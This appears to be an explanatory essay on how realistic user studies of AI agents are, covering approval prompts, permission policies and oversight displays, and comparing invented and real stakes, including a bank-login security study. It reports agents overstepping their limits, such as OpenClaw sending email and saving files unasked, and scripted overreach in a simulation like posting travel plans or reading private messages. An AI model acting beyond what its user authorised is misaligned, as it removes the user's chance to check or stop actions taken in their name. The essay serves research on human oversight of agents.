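# Invented documents or users' own files: how realistic are user studies of AI assistants?

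## What makes a study of an AI assistant realistic

In a user study of an AI assistant, researchers watch people work with the assistant and record what they accept, what they check and what they think of it afterwards. Researchers often invent the emails, files and deadlines, because real ones are private and an error in them could do harm. Participants then have little to lose, and anyone who designs or reads such a study has to decide how much that matters.

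In a laboratory study, a student might ask an AI agent to write to her professor about an unclear assignment. The agent reads some meeting notes, then writes an email and sends it. The researchers invented the notes and the professor, and the email goes out from a test account. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) describes sessions much like this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. If the same student did this at her own desk the night before the deadline, the agent would read her own notes and send the email from her own address to the person who will grade her. The two sessions would look almost the same on the screen. But if the agent confused two assignments, she could ignore the mistake in the laboratory, while at home she would have to explain it to her professor.

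### Agents and approval prompts

An AI agent is an assistant that acts for its user as well as answering questions. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, where it can read and write files, browse the web, run commands and send messages by email, WhatsApp or Telegram. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes ordinary uses, such as asking it to write a to-do list from recent conversations or find a refrigerator that fits a small apartment and a budget. The agent can combine web pages with local files, earlier conversations and stored user preferences.

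A user can catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent may send a wrong email before the user sees it. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. The prompt may include a preview, such as a draft message or the changes to a file. Designers choose how often prompts appear. Pochampally and colleagues suggest rules like the permissions on a phone, with the agent always asking before sending email, never asking before searching files, and asking once about writing files and remembering the answer. The version of OpenClaw in their study sent emails and wrote files without asking first. A finding about how people supervise agents therefore always depends partly on which prompts the agent in the study had.

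### Ecological validity and its neighbours

Suppose researchers want to know whether approval prompts help people catch emails to the wrong recipient. They randomly assign half their participants to see a prompt before each email and the other half to see none. *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online* (Wilson, Westgate and Aronson, 2025) gives the standard terms for judging the result. Internal validity is how confident one can be that the prompt, and nothing else, caused the difference between the groups. External validity is how far that causal relationship holds for other people, places and times.

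Researchers can test external validity by repeating a study in a different setting. Stanley Milgram found that volunteers at Yale would obey an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. The university's prestige might have explained their obedience, so Milgram repeated the experiment in a run-down office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, under the name of a fictitious research firm. Obedience fell slightly but remained high, which showed that the effect did not depend on the university setting.

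Ecological validity is how closely behaviour in a study matches behaviour in the everyday setting the study is about. A study can lack it even when its external validity looks good. The prompt experiment might give the same result with accountants as with students, and in three other countries, even though all of them would have clicked straight through the prompt in their own mail.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s, meant something much narrower by it. He was interested in how people use cues they can observe to judge things they cannot observe directly. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains his scheme with an observer who guesses a stranger's age. A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the stranger's actual age. Cue utilization is the correlation between the cue and the observer's guess, and achievement is the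 match between the guess and the actual age. In an inbox, an odd sender address has some ecological validity as a sign of fraud, whether or not the inbox's owner notices it. Because ecological validity in this sense is a property only of cues, it makes no sense to call a whole experiment ecologically valid.

Most people now use the term to mean something closer to another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design. In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) describe the "double standard" that prompted it, in which psychologists sample people carefully but generalize freely to situations they never sampled. Brunswik wanted experimenters to draw situations at random from the environment they wanted to generalize to or, failing that, to build situations that preserve its properties. In a study he published in 1944, an experimenter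 followed one student through her daily routine for four weeks, stopping her at random moments to ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The resulting 180 situations were a reasonable sample of what she saw, but they came from only one student.

The usual alternative to representative design is systematic design, in which the experimenter picks a few variables and combines their levels in equal numbers. A study of agents might cross high and low stakes with reversible and irreversible actions, which makes it easier to separate the effect of each variable. Brunswik objected that this breaks up variables that go together in real life and can produce combinations that never occur there. A representative study would instead sample the tasks people actually give agents over, say, a month, with dull tasks as common as they are in real use.

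Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, argue that the modern use of "ecological validity" has become too vague to be useful. Some writers treat it as a synonym for external validity. Others apply it to stimuli, tasks, or the room where the experiment takes place, and few define it or give a way to tell how much of it a study has. A critic can therefore claim that nearly any experiment lacks it. Similar objections date back to the 1890s, when Edward Thorndike timed hungry cats as they escaped from puzzle boxes and Wesley Mills protested that a cat in a small enclosure could not act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had simply called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything concretely unfit about them.

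In *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, Kihlstrom (2021) defends both meanings of the term, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. If a suspicious address predicts fraud in the invented inbox about as well as it does in a real one, people's responses to it are more likely to carry over. This may justify keeping the term, but it does not answer the more practical complaint of Holleman and colleagues that "the real world" is not a setting, and that researchers should name the setting they mean. "Students who let an agent send mail from their own account to someone who grades them" is specific enough that one can say how an experiment differs from it.

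Holleman and colleagues quote an older definition by the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner that starts from the participant. He considers a study ecologically valid to the extent that the environment its subjects experience has the properties the investigator assumes it has. If a researcher assumes that the student is writing to her professor, but the student believes she is writing to nobody, the study fails Bronfenbrenner's test even if the inbox looks lifelike.

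### Looking like life and working like life

Psychologists distinguish between the two kinds of realism in that example. Wilson and colleagues define mundane realism as the extent to which the events in a study are likely to occur in participants' normal lives. They define experimental realism as the extent to which the situation involves participants, so that they take it seriously and it has some impact on them. They add a third kind, psychological realism, which is the extent to which a study sets off the same psychological processes as everyday life, and they consider mundane realism the least important of the three.

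Their example of an odd-looking study that works is Cyberball, a computer game that researchers use to study rejection. A participant tosses a simulated ball with two other players, both controlled by software, until those two begin to throw only to each other. Hardly anyone meets this situation outside a laboratory, yet people who believe that real players have shut them out find it intensely unpleasant.

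Imagined situations can mislead in the opposite way. In an experiment by Bostyn and colleagues, described by Wilson and colleagues, participants had 20 seconds to decide whether to let five mice receive a painful shock or press a button that would send the shock to a single mouse. No mouse was shocked, but participants believed the shocks were real, and 84% pressed the button. Among people who only read an accurate description of the experiment, 66% said they would press it. These readers misjudged what people do when they think the mice are in front of them.

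A study of an agent with invented documents usually does well on mundane realism. The folders have plausible names, and the tasks, such as a student writing to a professor, are ones people really do. But polishing the documents doesn't ensure that the study has the other kinds of realism. More involvement from participants isn't always better, either. Wilson and colleagues point out that an experiment on boredom ought to bore people. Someone who approves an agent's fortieth file change of the day is probably not paying close attention, so a participant who studies each prompt carefully because she knows a researcher is watching may be too engaged to represent that person.

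### Trust, reliance and oversight

A study has to set off different psychological processes depending on what it claims to measure, which for AI assistants is usually trust, reliance or oversight. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the assistant when an error would have consequences. Reliance is what the user does with the assistant's work, such as accepting, checking, correcting or refusing it. Oversight is watching, approving, interrupting and checking an agent's actions. Oversight and reliance overlap, since a user who checks everything isn't relying on the agent very much.

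*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, links the difference between trust and reliance to how each is measured: questionnaires for trust, which is an attitude, and observation for reliance, which is a behaviour. The two may not match. At five to midnight, the student may think poorly of the agent but let it send the email anyway because she has no time to write one herself. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses such cases as "reliance without trust". She may also trust the agent entirely but read every draft because she is particular about her prose.

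Behaviour also needs interpretation, because a participant who accepts a suggestion may have already reached the same answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that a record of acceptance alone does not distinguish this case from real dependence on the system. Judging whether someone relied on an agent to the right degree also requires knowing whether the agent was right. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about OpenClaw, therefore makes no claims about how well users' trust fitted the agent, since the posts do not reveal how it actually performed.

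### Why trust needs something to lose

Researchers on trust in AI cite two definitions most. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party. Mayer and Davis restate this definition in a later field study and distinguish the willingness from its outcomes, the risks that a person then takes. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The first definition concerns an intention and the second an attitude, but both include the possibility of loss.

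*Trust Us* proposes that people decide whether they intend to depend on a system by weighing their attitude towards it against the risk they perceive. If this is right, when the perceived risk is close to zero, even participants with a low opinion of an agent will let it go ahead. Those who trust it and those who don't will both press "allow", so researchers can't distinguish them by what they pressed.

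Questionnaires may not avoid this problem either. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), people who are not vulnerable can cooperate without trust, and where there is no risk, they have confidence rather than trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes that experiments which simply ask users whether they trust a model on a trivial task evaluate neither trust nor trustworthiness. It proposes studying trust only on tasks that would take a person considerable effort and that leave them vulnerable. Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system, so an expert can examine it without risking any loss.

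If participants had nothing to lose, what a study records as trust may be something else, perhaps a rating of how well the email was written. This is a worse problem than doubt about whether laboratory results carry over, because a study that finds an effect on trust only in the laboratory has still found an effect on trust. Wilson and colleagues would class the problem as a failure of construct validity, which is the correct identification of what a study's variables stand for.

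Vulnerability comes in degrees, and people can feel some even in a laboratory. The student may not want to look careless in front of the experimenter, or she may picture her actual professor as she reads the draft. Her rating might also predict fairly well how she would feel about real mail, although the experiment with the mice is a reason to be cautious about such predictions. None of these definitions specifies how much a person must stand to lose before her attitude counts as trust. A study with invented documents therefore may or may not measure trust, and its authors should explain what the participants thought was at risk.

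A study can differ from everyday use in more than its consequences. The data may belong to the participant or to a fictional person. The task may be one she needed to do anyway or one a researcher gave her. She may be working to a real deadline or to the end of a 45-minute session. The agent's work may go to a professor, a colleague or a test account, and an experimenter may be in the room. She may be using the agent for the first time or approving its actions for the hundredth time.

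## Stating the claim, and what experiments with invented documents can support

Which of these differences matters depends on what the study has to establish, so the designer's first step is to write the claim as one sentence, before choosing tasks or inventing files. "People don't trust agents with email" is too vague, because it could mean that some people object when an agent sends mail unasked, that most people do, or that people mind this more than they mind an agent searching their files. An invented inbox can test some of these claims well enough but is nearly useless for others.

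### Five kinds of claim

Most claims about how people supervise agents are of five kinds. The student who emails her professor can illustrate all of them, with made-up findings:

1. A reaction exists. Some students object when an agent sends an email without showing it to them first.
2. A reaction is common or strong. Three-quarters of students object, or they object so much that they stop using the agent.
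3. One design beats another. Students catch more wrong emails with a preview than without one.
4. Tasks rank in a certain order. Students want more control over sending email than over searching files.
5. Behaviour changes over time. Students read the preview carefully in the first week and ignore it by the fourth.

Realistic stakes matter most for claims about how common or strong a reaction is. If people approve emails in the laboratory that they would stop at home, the measured approval rate is wrong, and researchers can't tell from the study alone by how much. Realistic stakes matter almost as much for claims about change over time, which also require a longer study. People may start reading previews after an agent embarrasses them and stop after months in which nothing goes wrong. A study without consequences leaves out the experiences that would lead to either change.

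Whether an experiment with invented documents can support a claim about the order of tasks depends on how the tasks differ. Sending an email and searching a folder are different actions even when every document is fictional. But if two tasks differ mainly in how much harm an error would do, inventing the documents removes most of that difference, and people may treat the tasks alike for that reason.

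Invented documents are less of a problem for comparing designs than for estimating everyday error rates, because both groups work under the same pretence. Suppose that 60% of participants approve a wrong email without a preview and 40% approve it with one. If the pretence made participants more careless and raised both rates by ten points, the everyday rates would be 50% and 30%, and the preview would still reduce wrong approvals by 20 points. The error doesn't always cancel out. If participants care so little that they approve everything, the study can't show a difference between designs. A preview also helps only those who read it, so its measured benefit depends on how much the study encourages reading.

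Realistic stakes matter least for showing that a reaction exists. If people object to an agent's behaviour even when they have nothing to lose, that is enough to establish the objection. A lack of objections is weaker evidence, since it may only mean that nobody cared about a fictional professor. Trust is an exception because, when participants aren't vulnerable, even the claim that they trust the agent is in doubt.

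### Delegation regret in the OpenClaw experiment

The OpenClaw experiment is best suited to showing that a reaction exists. Pochampally and colleagues chose 20 undergraduate computer science students at Virginia Tech from 64 who answered a screening survey, and paid each $20 for a session of about 45 minutes. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything like it. The study machine held mock tuition statements, sample meeting notes and fabricated internship offers, and the agent had a test email account.

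Every student did the same five tasks in the same order. The agent searched a folder for a tuition deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the student rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales, including trust and "approval preference" (how much the student wanted the agent to ask before acting). The student also wrote down what was most confusing or risky.

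The email task had the lowest average trust rating, at 3.10, while the other four tasks scored between 3.80 and 3.95. It also had the highest approval preference, at 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the others. The submission check, which the researchers had designed to have the highest stakes, scored 3.80 for trust and only 2.40 for approval preference.

Pochampally and colleagues used a Friedman test, which ranks the tasks within each participant, to check whether these differences were larger than expected by chance. They were for trust (χ²(4) = 16.08, p = .003) and more strongly for approval preference (χ²(4) = 34.95, p < .001). Kendall's W, which measures participants' agreement on the ranking from 0 to 1, was .20 for trust and .44 for approval preference. In pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons, approval preference was higher for the email than for every other task,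 and trust was lower for the email than for the file search, the internship comparison and the submission check. The students' ratings of how much supervision the agent needed and how much they wanted to verify its work didn't differ reliably between tasks.

The written comments help explain the ratings. All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorization. They saw a milder version in the schedule task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

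The email task told students to have the agent send the message, and the agent did. The students still wanted a second chance to stop the agent before it sent the message. One participant admitted prompting it to send the email but thought a person should review it first, because they might have wanted to add or leave out some context.

This evidence is weaker than "20 out of 20" sounds. The students were answering a question about what was confusing or risky, which invites complaints. Before they started, 15 of the 20 had listed security and unintended actions among their concerns. None of the seven scales measured regret, so the researchers inferred it from comments that appeared alongside good ratings for the result. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, 3.70, so some students may have disliked the email itself. A person can also want an agent to ask next time without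 much regretting that it didn't ask this time. Still, all 20 students raised the same objection to a harmless email, which makes it hard to deny that the reaction exists.

Pochampally and colleagues go further and argue that students would most likely feel at least as much regret with real documents. The students objected even though they knew the email was going to a test account, so they should object more when the stakes are higher. If this is right, the study sets a lower limit on the strength of the reaction as well as showing that it exists. The argument assumes that the pretence can only have weakened the reaction. The experiment could not check this because every student used invented documents.

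On average, the students also agreed that they were comfortable with OpenClaw only in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or another low-risk setting (4.00 out of 5), and that they would hesitate to use it with real personal accounts (3.85). Their trust ratings of almost 4 for the other tasks come from such a sandbox, so it would be a mistake to quote them as a measure of how much students trust agents in general.

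### When only the description has high stakes

Pochampally and colleagues also make a claim about the order of tasks. They suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and other people can see it, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect. Their evidence is the contrast between the email, which they class as moderate-stakes, and the submission check, which they class as high-stakes.

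The high stakes of the submission check existed only in the task description. No student's grade depended on the invented assignment. The task is labeled irreversible in the design, but the agent only named the file that looked ready and didn't submit anything. By contrast, the agent in the email task sent a message before anyone had seen it. A student whose own final project is due in ten minutes might be much more anxious about which file the agent picks. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their fixed order may have affected the results, so they claim only that high stakes are not enough by themselves to produce the email pattern. Testing even that claim would require a task in which participants felt the stakes.

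He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked people how risky their tasks seemed instead of deciding this themselves. Nine people in a pilot study rated ten everyday tasks for an AI assistant. Their ratings put paying off a $12,000 credit card debt from a savings account in the high-risk half, and booking flights between London and Amsterdam in the low-risk half. This is a sensible way to learn which tasks people consider risky. However, the 248 people in the main experiment worked in a simulation where the savings account didn't exist, so they could be as casual about the debt as about the flights.

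A similar flattening may have occurred in an experiment on permission systems, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In August 2026, Yan recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds and paid them $10 for about 11 minutes. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions, including morning email and a trip to the airport. Seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond anything the user had asked for.

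One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. Thirty let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People clearly distinguish between actions even in a simulation. But 12 let the agent buy $12 of travel insurance, and 12 let it read private messages. Perhaps people mind these two actions equally, or reading private messages may seem harmless when they don't belong to a real person.

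### Comparing designs under the same pretence

Yan's main question was which permission system gives the best protection. One group decided on every action. For another group of 44, a language model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. Another 35 people set their own rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

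People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of overreach actions, 97 of 245 (40%), compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those with the model's help. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of people with the model's help (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan later added participants to the rule-writing group without random assignment, but the gap with per-action approval was similar, at 25.0 points, among participants from the original randomized sample.

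The rules failed mostly because participants used them to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about an overreach action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. All three groups worked under the same pretence, so it is less likely to have created the gap, but it could have changed the gap's size. Choosing "ask" creates little work when the whole simulated day takes about two minutes to supervise. Someone who expected months of prompts about their own bank account might write firmer rules.

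Invented documents can also distort a comparison by removing knowledge a user would have. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless unless one remembers what came before. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable.

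The study assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of the approval prompt, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The description and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% |
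| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The researchers devised the arrangement around consequences themselves, and its separate benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with this arrangement than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

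The two shorter prompts didn't show the user's instruction, and the volunteers hadn't written it. A person who had told her agent to send only totals would probably remember doing so, so the short prompts may work better in everyday use than they did here. The median decision took longer with the consequence-based prompt (33 seconds) than with the short description (16 seconds). Volunteers in a 20-minute session have nothing else to do with the extra time, but a user with her own work waiting may go straight to the button.

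An artificial setting can also hide a difference between designs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the last study, participants imagined that they had given the agent some tasks and were returning to find them finished. They judged some answers using the agent's usual record of its steps, and others using a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

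Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the usual record and 77% with the new display, a difference that means little in such a small study. They found errors somewhat faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted an incorrect answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The size of that difference is also uncertain, since its confidence interval begins just above zero.

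Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the setting may have evened out the accuracy scores. Participants had a browser, and many checked the agent's work by doing the whole task themselves. Several said they wouldn't check so thoroughly in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. If people check less outside the study, they may depend more on whichever display they have, and the time it saves and the false confidence it gives could matter more than they did in the study.

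Another problem with asking participants to imagine that they set a task is that nobody knows exactly what the user wanted. In the first of the three studies, participants ran the agent live on three tasks from the researchers and one of their own. One of the researchers' tasks was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ticket prices varied by day, and the participants who took this into account disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. A family about to buy the passes would know which days it could go. Researchers who invent a task also have to invent the right answer, and a participant who gives a different one isn't necessarily supervising the agent badly.

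In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people worked with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The experiment varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they supervised the steps, which gave four combinations. Editing and supervising let people fix flawed plans and execution errors, and could improve the results. This involvement also increased their mental effort, lowered their confidence in their decisions, and made the plan worse in some tasks.

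The experiment also measured "calibrated trust". Participants said whether they trusted a plan, or its execution, to give a correct outcome, and the researchers checked their answers against the actual quality. Being involved didn't make people better at judging this, partly because wrong plans often looked plausible. People can judge whether a plan will work without having anything to lose, so the simulation probably weakens this finding less than it would weaken a rating of general trust.

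Participants who lose nothing when an agent makes an error also lose nothing by stopping it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people notice dark patterns, which are web designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. The 22 participants, paid $25 an hour, each did eight tasks alone with fictional personal details. In eight more tasks, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, at work. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

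Tang and colleagues write that supervising the agent helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table of results shows an improvement in 10 tasks, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. Some of the improvements were large, such as the rise in avoidance from 33% to 80% with the ticked boxes and similar defaults. Yet people reported noticing fewer dark patterns when supervising than when working alone, because they tended to look only at the part of the page the agent was using.

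They avoided the manipulation largely by ending the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, often without identifying the trick. Stopping was easy because they were watching a recording and didn't have to go without a product. Someone who needed the product might have let the agent continue. The study is therefore better evidence that people's attention narrows while they watch an agent than that watching protects them.

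### How often, and for how long

The researchers chose how many mistakes there would be in these six experiments, so the percentages are unreliable estimates of how often people miss an agent's mistakes in ordinary use. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach. A person who sees so many bad requests in a few minutes has good reason to stay alert, whereas outside an experiment a bad request might follow weeks of harmless ones.

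The percentages also depend on what the researchers count as a mistake. Yan's experiment counted approving the call to the airport as a failure to block overreach, but a traveller might be glad of the call. Among the people who decided on every action, the approval rate for overreach was 40%, or 32% without the airport call. If the trips had been their own, participants could have said afterwards which actions they had wanted, and the researchers wouldn't have needed to decide for them.

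The study by Tang and colleagues raises the same doubt. Only 25% of people working alone avoided the design that pushed them into disclosing information, but the information was about a person who didn't exist. The figure may therefore be a poor guide to how readily they would give out their own phone numbers.

None of the six experiments can support a claim about change over time, since participants supervised the agent for an hour or less. Yan expects standing rules to save more effort over a longer period, because people set each rule only once but would otherwise have to keep answering the prompts it replaces. This is plausible, but it assumes that people keep answering the remaining prompts in the same way. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation, the weakening of attention to a repeated prompt, to become the main danger when violations are rare. An experiment with twelve decisions,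 half of them about unsafe requests, can't test this.

The table sets out what each experiment can support.

| Study | Participants and pay | Whose data | What could go wrong for the participant | Main measure | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally and colleagues | 20 students; $20 for about 45 minutes | Invented files and a test email account | Nothing beyond embarrassment in the session | Ratings after each task; written comments | A reaction exists: people object when an agent sends email without a preview |
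| He and colleagues | 248 people | Invented accounts and bookings in a simulation | No loss of money or bookings | Quality of plans and results; whether trust matched quality | One design beats another: taking part can improve results but doesn't improve judgement of them |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Three studies of 12 technology employees | Public web pages; mostly researchers' tasks, with one of the participant's own in the first study | A poor answer to their own request in the first study; otherwise only a wrong judgement | Accuracy, time and confidence | A reaction exists: people accept wrong answers that look reasonable. Comparisons of displays are tentative |
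| Tang and colleagues | 22 adults; $25 an hour | Fictional personal details and recordings of an agent | No unwanted purchase or disclosure | Whether people avoided each dark pattern; what they noticed | A reaction exists: attention narrows while people watch an agent. The benefit of watching is less certain |
| Yan | 113 adults; $10 for about 11 minutes | A fictional user's day | No loss of money, messages or privacy | Share of overreach actions blocked | One design beats another: deciding on each action blocked more than writing rules in advance |
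| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers; unpaid | Invented workflows | No leak of their own data | Share of unsafe and safe requests approved | One design beats another: people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more facts. The benefit of arranging the facts is uncertain |

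## What happens when the same task is done with pretend and with real stakes

None of the six experiments gave some participants invented documents and others their own, so they can't show how much the pretence changed people's behaviour. Research in online security and economics offers more direct comparisons. In one experiment, bank customers did the same tasks with either a fictional person's account or their own. Other researchers have compared laboratory results with records of everyday browsing, and economists have compared what people say they would pay with what they actually pay.

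### Bank customers and three signs of an attack

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to do five short online banking tasks. The researchers recruited participants around Harvard University, and 61 of the 67 were students. Each participant sat alone in a classroom with a laptop and received $25. The first task needed no login, and the second began with a normal one. At each of the last three logins, software on the laptop changed what the browser displayed to make logging in look less and less safe, although the connection to the bank was secure throughout.

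The first sign of an attack, which was easy to miss, was that the browser no longer showed "https" or the lock icon that marks a secure connection. At the next login, a notice claiming that the bank was upgrading the feature replaced the site-authentication image, a picture that each customer chooses in advance. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without seeing this image. At the last login, a full-page browser warning replaced the password page. It mentioned a possible attempt to intercept the customer's data and recommended closing the site, but participants could click through it and log in anyway.

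The researchers assigned people to three groups in rotation. Nineteen role-played a fictional doctor, who would bear the consequences of any mistake. The doctor was catching up on banking errands on a Sunday afternoon, and participants logged in with details from a sheet of paper. Another 20 played the same doctor but also read that the doctor had chosen this bank for its security and wanted to protect the password. The remaining 28 used their own accounts. Their instructions didn't mention security, but their passwords appeared to be at risk.

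The table shows how many people in each group entered the password despite each sign. The totals fall because the researchers left out anyone whose response they couldn't verify.

| Sign of an attack | Role-playing | Role-playing, with the paragraph on security | Own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "https" or lock icon | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Site-authentication image missing | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 (92%) |
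| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Schechter and colleagues counted how many signs each participant ignored before first refusing to log in, then compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses the ranks of the scores. The role-players, taken together, ignored more signs than the people using their own accounts (p = 0.037). The own-account group also differed from the role-players who had read about security (p = 0.038), but not reliably from those who had not (p = 0.184).

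That last comparison is the cleanest of the three, because neither group had read anything about security. Both significant results depend on the group given the extra paragraph, which behaved least securely. Schechter and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions may have made those participants more aware that they were playing a part. But the two role-playing groups didn't differ reliably either (p = 0.489), so the paragraph may have had no effect.

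### How large the difference was

At the warning page, 22 of the 35 role-players (63%) entered the password, compared with 8 of the 22 people using their own accounts (36%). The difference is about 26 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 52 points, so the data are compatible with almost no effect and with a very large one. If only the plain role-players are counted, the difference is 19 points, and the interval runs from −11 to 50 points, where a negative value means that role-players entered the password less often.

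Including three people whom the researchers left out could also change the result. All three were using their own accounts and said afterwards that they had entered their passwords at the warning page, but the software had recorded no password. If they remembered correctly, 11 of 25 people in the own-account group logged in, and the difference shrinks to 19 points, with an interval that now includes zero (−6 to 44). If the software's record was correct, 8 of 25 logged in, and the difference grows to 31 points.

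Some role-players forgot or disregarded their instructions and logged in to their own accounts. The researchers let them continue and counted them as role-players, which probably made the groups look more alike. Recruitment may have had a similar effect. Three people refused to sign the consent form because of security concerns, and five others said they couldn't remember their passwords or the answers to their security questions. Schechter and colleagues couldn't tell whether those five had forgotten or were uncomfortable logging in. Only the own-account group needed real passwords, so that group may have lost some of its more cautious members if the five would have been in it.

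The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people take more care with their own accounts, but poor evidence of how much more, so the 26-point figure shouldn't be used to correct the results of other studies. The researchers point out that the only way to learn how much role-playing affected a particular study is to repeat that study without it.

They also describe an earlier study by Whalen and Inkpen that helps explain why role-playing might matter. Participants shopped online with login and credit card details supplied by the researchers, who asked them to treat the details as their own. The instruction evidently didn't work on everyone, since many participants didn't check whether a page was secure because, they said, the data wasn't theirs.

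### Real accounts didn't make people vigilant

Almost everyone who used their own account still logged in without the image, although the bank had told them not to. All 27 ignored the missing "https" and lock icon. Real stakes can only change people's behaviour if they notice that something is wrong and realize it is dangerous.

If the experiment had ended with the missing image, 100% of the role-players and 92% of the own-account group would have logged in, and the researchers might have concluded that role-playing hardly matters. The larger gap appeared at a later warning, which about half of the participants heeded. Similarly, if an AI agent puts a slightly wrong figure in an email, people may miss it both in an invented inbox and in their own. Equal error rates would then show that the mistake was hard to see, not that people care equally about both inboxes.

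The warning page also came last for everyone. Participants had already seen two odd things by then, and may have grown suspicious or guessed what the study was about. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of their response was due to the warning itself. The order was the same for all three groups, though, so it is less of a problem for comparing them.

The tasks in the own-account group were still artificial. To avoid collecting private information, the researchers asked participants only whether certain numbers, such as the number of pennies in their balance, were odd or even, which nobody needs to know. Schechter and colleagues acknowledge that a customer with a bill due that evening has a much better reason to click through a warning, so the everyday rate could be higher than 36%. It could also be lower, since participants may have felt safe in a university classroom or felt obliged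 to earn their $25.

In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, Patrick (2007) argues that the everyday rate is lower. He points to demand characteristics, which are cues to what researchers expect of participants. The flyers had invited people to "help make online banking better", and the task sheets instructed them to bank online. Refusing to log in would have meant failing the task and, as far as the participants knew, spoiling the study. Patrick adds that people are inclined to obey researchers and that they accept a risk more easily when it grows in small steps. He also argues that the results may be missing up to eight privacy-minded customers, counting the three people who refused consent and the five who forgot their login details.

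In a comment on the essay, a colleague of one of the study's authors replied that people who dislike being watched aren't necessarily good at spotting a missing image, and that forgetting a password is common. Even if all eight had joined the own-account group and refused to log in when the image disappeared, 23 of 33 people (70%) would still have entered their passwords, so the finding that most people ignore the missing image would still hold.

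Patrick's points about obedience are harder to dismiss, but they concern the overall rates more than the difference between groups, because everyone did similar tasks in the same setting. Pressure to please the researchers might even have narrowed the difference, because role-players had little reason to resist it, while some people using real accounts might have logged in against their better judgement.

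He suggests hiding the login inside another task, such as preparing an investment plan, that requires participants to look up their bank balances. Each person would log in only once, so the study would need more people. The banking would feel less like a test, but the investment plan would still be the researchers' idea.

### Browser warnings in laboratories and in everyday use

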